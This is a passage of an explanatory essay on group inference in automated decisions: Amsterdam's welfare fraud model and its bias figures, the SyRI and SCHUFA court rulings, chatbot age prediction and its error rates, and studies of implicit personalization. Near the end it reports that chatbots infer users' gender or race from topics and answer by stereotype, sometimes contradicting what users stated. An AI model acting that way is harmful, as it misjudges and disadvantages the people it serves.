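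The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and a different employee made the final decision. The city consulted the accounting firm Deloitte and its own privacy officials, and both approved. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

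The city decided it would consider the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. It first tried the model on old applications, which investigators checked again without consequences for the applicants. These are Lighthouse's figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
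| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, in the second row. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. But it was biased against Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row. The same conflict between measures arose over COMPAS. Caseworkers were biased in the other direction and were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch citizens.

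The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved an investigation and more to non-Western applicants who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicious applications and non-Western nationality or traits correlated with it. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. A gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

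In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Wrongful flags now fell more heavily on Dutch applicants and on women, who were 22% more likely than men to be flagged in error. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports traces the excess of flags to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have corrected this excess.

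In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because he could not justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000. Its manager wanted another year of testing, and one of the data scientists objected that the city was returning to caseworkers who were also biased against women and Dutch citizens. That is a fair criticism of Groot Wassink's reason. The better reason to stop was that using the model led to more investigations without finding many more errors, so the city had no benefit to weigh against the wrongful flags.

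### When a score counts as a decision

Dutch judges had already stopped another fraud system, SyRI. It let public bodies link 17 categories of their records, including those on work, tax, property and housing. The system gave points for each sign of risk, and anyone who scored above a cut-off could be the subject of a risk report. The government could keep the report for two years without telling the person.

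In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify linking data and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves, but they objected to the secrecy. The state would not reveal the indicators, in case people adjusted their behaviour. As a result, nobody could check whether SyRI used poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, and people could hardly defend themselves against a report. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants argued that extra checks there would find more fraud and confirm the districts' reputation, the feedback loop described above. The court did not think this targeting was always unlawful, but it held that the law lacked safeguards against bias.

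The judges left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. That article protects people from decisions made entirely by a computer that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. An agency can try to avoid this rule by saying that its score is only advice and a human decides.

The EU's Court of Justice largely closed that route in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The Court described scoring as "assigning a person to a group of other persons with comparable characteristics"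 and expecting similar behaviour.

The Court held that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the score was produced. Such scoring is therefore forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may allow, so the ruling does not outlaw welfare fraud scores.

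It is uncertain whether the ruling would have covered the childcare model. Officials reviewed every selected claim and left at least 30% of them uncut, so they were far from refusing almost everyone. But a high score alone delayed a new applicant's first payment, which could be a significant effect for a poor family.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet in Austria, the Court also ruled that a person subject to an automated decision must receive an understandable explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis received no such explanation of his COMPAS score in Wisconsin.

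## Chatbots that estimate a user's age

In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18 and to limit what the chatbot will write for them. The estimate is a group inference, since asking about homework on weekday evenings suggests a teenager only because other people who do so have often been teenagers. But OpenAI treats the people it selects better than the Dutch benefits office did, because it tells them that their account has changed and lets adults prove the estimate wrong.

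### Why companies started to guess

Panzer counted seven lawsuits against OpenAI in 2025 alleging psychological harm from ChatGPT (*OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). Families of teenagers who had mental health crises or died by suicide had also sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters (Bloomberg, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). In October 2025, the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month and introduce a system to check ages (Fortune, 2025).

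OpenAI also had a commercial reason to estimate users' ages. It wanted to offer an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, so it had to tell adults from minors. It postponed the launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

### How ChatGPT sorts its users

In September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to estimate users' ages and to treat people of uncertain age as minors until they proved otherwise, according to brainai-pro's summary of the announcement, *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses: how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of their conversations. The estimate can override the date of birth a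 user entered when signing up.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has moved accounts whose users it judges to be under 18 to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. It restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The account stays open and shows no advertisements.

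When the estimate moves someone out of the adult version, OpenAI emails them and shows a prompt. The user can then prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government document (Italy may require both). Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

Google has used a similar model in Europe since 2020. Google applies the restricted settings first and lifts them once the model is confident that a user who claims to be an adult is one (Kroeber-Riel, 2025, *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe*). In the United States, the model uses signals such as past searches and the kinds of YouTube videos a person watches (Brooks, 2025, *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*). A stored payment method is also a signal, according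 to Google. Users the model classifies as minors lose personalized advertising, location history in Maps and adults-only apps. They too get an email and can correct a mistake with a selfie or a document.

### One flag in three

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 100 are minors. The system flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. That makes 90 minors and 45 adults, so one in three flagged users is an adult, although the system classifies 94.5% of all users correctly.

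The share of flags that are wrong depends on who uses the product. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, as might happen with an office tool, the same error rates would flag 18 minors and 49 adults, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

The 5% is also an average. People of 18 probably use a chatbot much as people of 17 do, so most mistakes are likely to fall on young adults. The 45 adults might be spread like this:

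| | Under 18 | 18 to 20 | 21 or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Flagged | 90 | 29 | 16 |
| Share flagged | 90% | 29% | 2% |

A company that published only the 5% figure would conceal that it asks nearly three in ten of its youngest adults to prove their age. A chatbot might also underestimate the age of teachers and parents who ask about schoolwork.

### What is known about the errors

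Neither OpenAI nor Google gives error rates, overall or by group, in its explanations of these systems. The only figure in the press comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's system at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system meets industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The 12% figure is hard to judge without the error rate for adults, because a system that classified everyone as a minor would miss no minors.

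For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested whether the system would identify users as minors. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teen version. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on usage over time, and testers may not behave like real teenagers. Still, stating their age was the plainest evidence a child could give in a chat, and OpenAI had promised to err on the side of safety when in doubt.

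Some adults complain that these systems mistake them for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described paying subscribers who were placed in the teen version and objected to sending a selfie to get out. Adults had similar trouble with YouTube's system, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). These reports show that the errors happen, but only the companies can measure how often.

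Some of the difficulty is inherent in judging age from conversation. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) reports a test in which 50 adults read conversations and judged whether the speaker was a minor. On 40 items that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, the readers were right 72.6% of the time, and on borderline cases 54.8%, only slightly better than chance. Software with access to an account's history has more information than these readers did, but it also has to classify borderline cases.

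Language models can be good at identifying teenagers when people mention their age or school. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' dependence on companion chatbots, used a language model to find Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model found 74% of the teenagers' posts, and 95% of the posts it picked were by teenagers. The 95% figure would be lower for a chatbot with a smaller share of minors among its users. Teenagers wrote about three in ten of the test posts, and the model wrongly picked about 1.6% of the others. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users were minors, a model with the same error rates would flag 74 minors and 14 adults, so about one flag in six would be wrong, compared with one in 22 in the test.

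### What makes the inference easier to defend

The strongest point in favour of estimating a user's age is that documents already record it, so an adult can prove his age with a passport. No document can show whether a driver will crash next year, and even six months of monitored driving only puts him in a smaller risk class. A selfie is a weaker remedy than a passport, because Persona apparently estimates age from the face, which replaces one group inference with another.

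The estimate also spares most people an identity check. The company in the example would ask 900 adults for proof if it checked everyone, but it asks only 45 when it uses the estimate. Kroeber-Riel argued on Google's behalf that universal checks would threaten privacy and exclude people without identity documents. Google has an interest in avoiding strict rules, but these numbers support this part of its case. Simply believing users protects children less well, since a 13-year-old can type any birth year.

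The restriction is mild compared with a prison sentence or a demand for €8,000. An adult in the teen version can still get help with a tax form or a cover letter, though the chatbot may refuse to write a violent scene for a novelist. Minors stay flagged only until they turn 18, and everyone has been a minor, so the rule does not single out the same people for life, as a price based on genes would.

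The limits are also meant to help the people flagged. As with COMPAS, a wrong flag does less harm when it brings help, but this assumes that the teen version is safer. Common Sense Media ran the same 201 crisis prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the August launch. The chatbot urged the user to involve a trusted adult in 87% of replies before the launch and 94% after, but the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. It refused explicit sexual role play in both periods. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two tests, so the launch may not explain the differences. The teen version does protect users from some content, but it is doubtful that it protects them in the kind of conversations that led to the lawsuits.

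Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18, so someone it mistakes for a minor can lose the whole account. *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users, describes a paused Claude account and a face check that failed every time. The verification link would expire after 28 days, and the saved chats could not be recovered after that. One post can't show how common this is, but a face check is an obvious obstacle for people who can't see whether the camera has caught their face. Companies that impose heavier penalties have a stronger obligation to give users a second way to prove their age.

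Laws in some American states require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. If the store has seen proof of a user's age, the chatbot company doesn't need to estimate it, but its decision then depends on the accuracy of the store's record.

### What counts against it

Appeals mainly correct the mistake of treating adults as minors. The 45 adults in the example have a reason to complain, but the 10 minors whom the system missed do not, especially if they lied about their age to get the adult version. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that a teenager can object to losing protections too soon, but few who wanted the adult version will do so. A company that adjusted its system in response to complaints would learn about the adults but rarely about the missed minors, much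 as the Dutch fraud records contained only the fraud that officials had looked for. Independent tests like Common Sense Media's are a better check on whether the system misses minors.

To find 90 minors, the company in the example also has to analyse the activity of all 1,000 users, including the 855 adults it doesn't flag. OpenAI exempts people who have verified their age, so adults who don't want to be analysed have to identify themselves instead. Someone who talks to a chatbot about an illness or their marriage might reasonably want to avoid both.

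Data that reveals age also reveals other traits. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers asked language models to predict people's age bracket, sex and religion from their chatbot conversations or search histories. In their sample answers for the models, questions about registering to vote for the first time point to a young adult, and searches for temple opening times and Diwali events point to a religion. OpenAI's help page describes predicting only age, but the conversations would support the other predictions equally well, so the safeguard against those uses is the company's restraint.

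The objection that errors fall unequally on different groups is the hardest to assess, because nobody outside the companies can measure those errors. European users might be able to use their legal right to contest serious automated decisions, but losing access to violent role play may not count as serious. Publishing the share of adults flagged, broken down at least by age and disability, would take a company little effort and would show whether the 45 flagged adults are a cross-section of its users or mostly students.

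### Guesses that nobody announces

The testers who told ChatGPT they were 13 got replies fit for a 13-year-old, while their accounts stayed in the adult category. The chatbot's replies can therefore depend on the conversation, regardless of the account settings. Researchers call it implicit personalization when a model infers a user's traits from hints and changes its answers to match.

*Reading Between the Prompts*, a 2025 study, used artificial conversations full of stereotyped topics to test whether chatbots infer users' traits. When users gave no information about themselves, every model inferred traits from the topics, particularly gender and race. Other users began by describing themselves. In one conversation, a man states his sex and later mentions clothing design, a hobby associated with women. All the models sometimes made assumptions about gender that contradicted what the user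 had told them. A user's own statement therefore did not reliably override the stereotype, whereas a passport settles a user's age with Persona.

Such guesses matter if they change the advice a chatbot gives. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models that inferred a user's race, income, disability, gender or age drew on stereotypes in their answers. The conversations in *Reading Between the Prompts* were written to be full of cues, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary user gets worse advice.

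Models do not respond to every cue about a user. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) gave models that accept speech a choice between equally good options that differed only in whether they suited men or women. When told the speaker's gender in writing, the models almost always chose the matching option. When they had only the voice, they chose much as they did with no information. Even with no information, they leaned towards the options for women, so a company that stopped its chatbot from guessing would still have to decide what the chatbot assumes about everyone.

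Users can hardly notice any of this because they see only their own answers, so detecting it requires comparing pairs of conversations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 scenarios, each a five-turn exchange in which only small cues to race, gender or age vary, such as a food or a hobby. Every version ends with the same request for five films. The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so any difference between the lists must come from the cues. The difference need not come from a guess about race, though, since a hobby is also direct evidence of someone's taste. A user who mentions cooking and gets a film about a chef has no grievance, but if the model chooses films for the ethnic group that his recipe suggests, it has used the recipe as a proxy for ethnicity.

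ChatGPT's age setting shows users which category OpenAI has put them in and directs them to a way to change it. These experiments include no such setting, so a user would have to suspect a guess before disputing it. Companies could list a chatbot's guesses in the same way, but storing a label for someone's race or religion would create a new risk. For those traits, it would be safer to train the model to rely on what users say about themselves and to ask when the answer depends on something they have not said.
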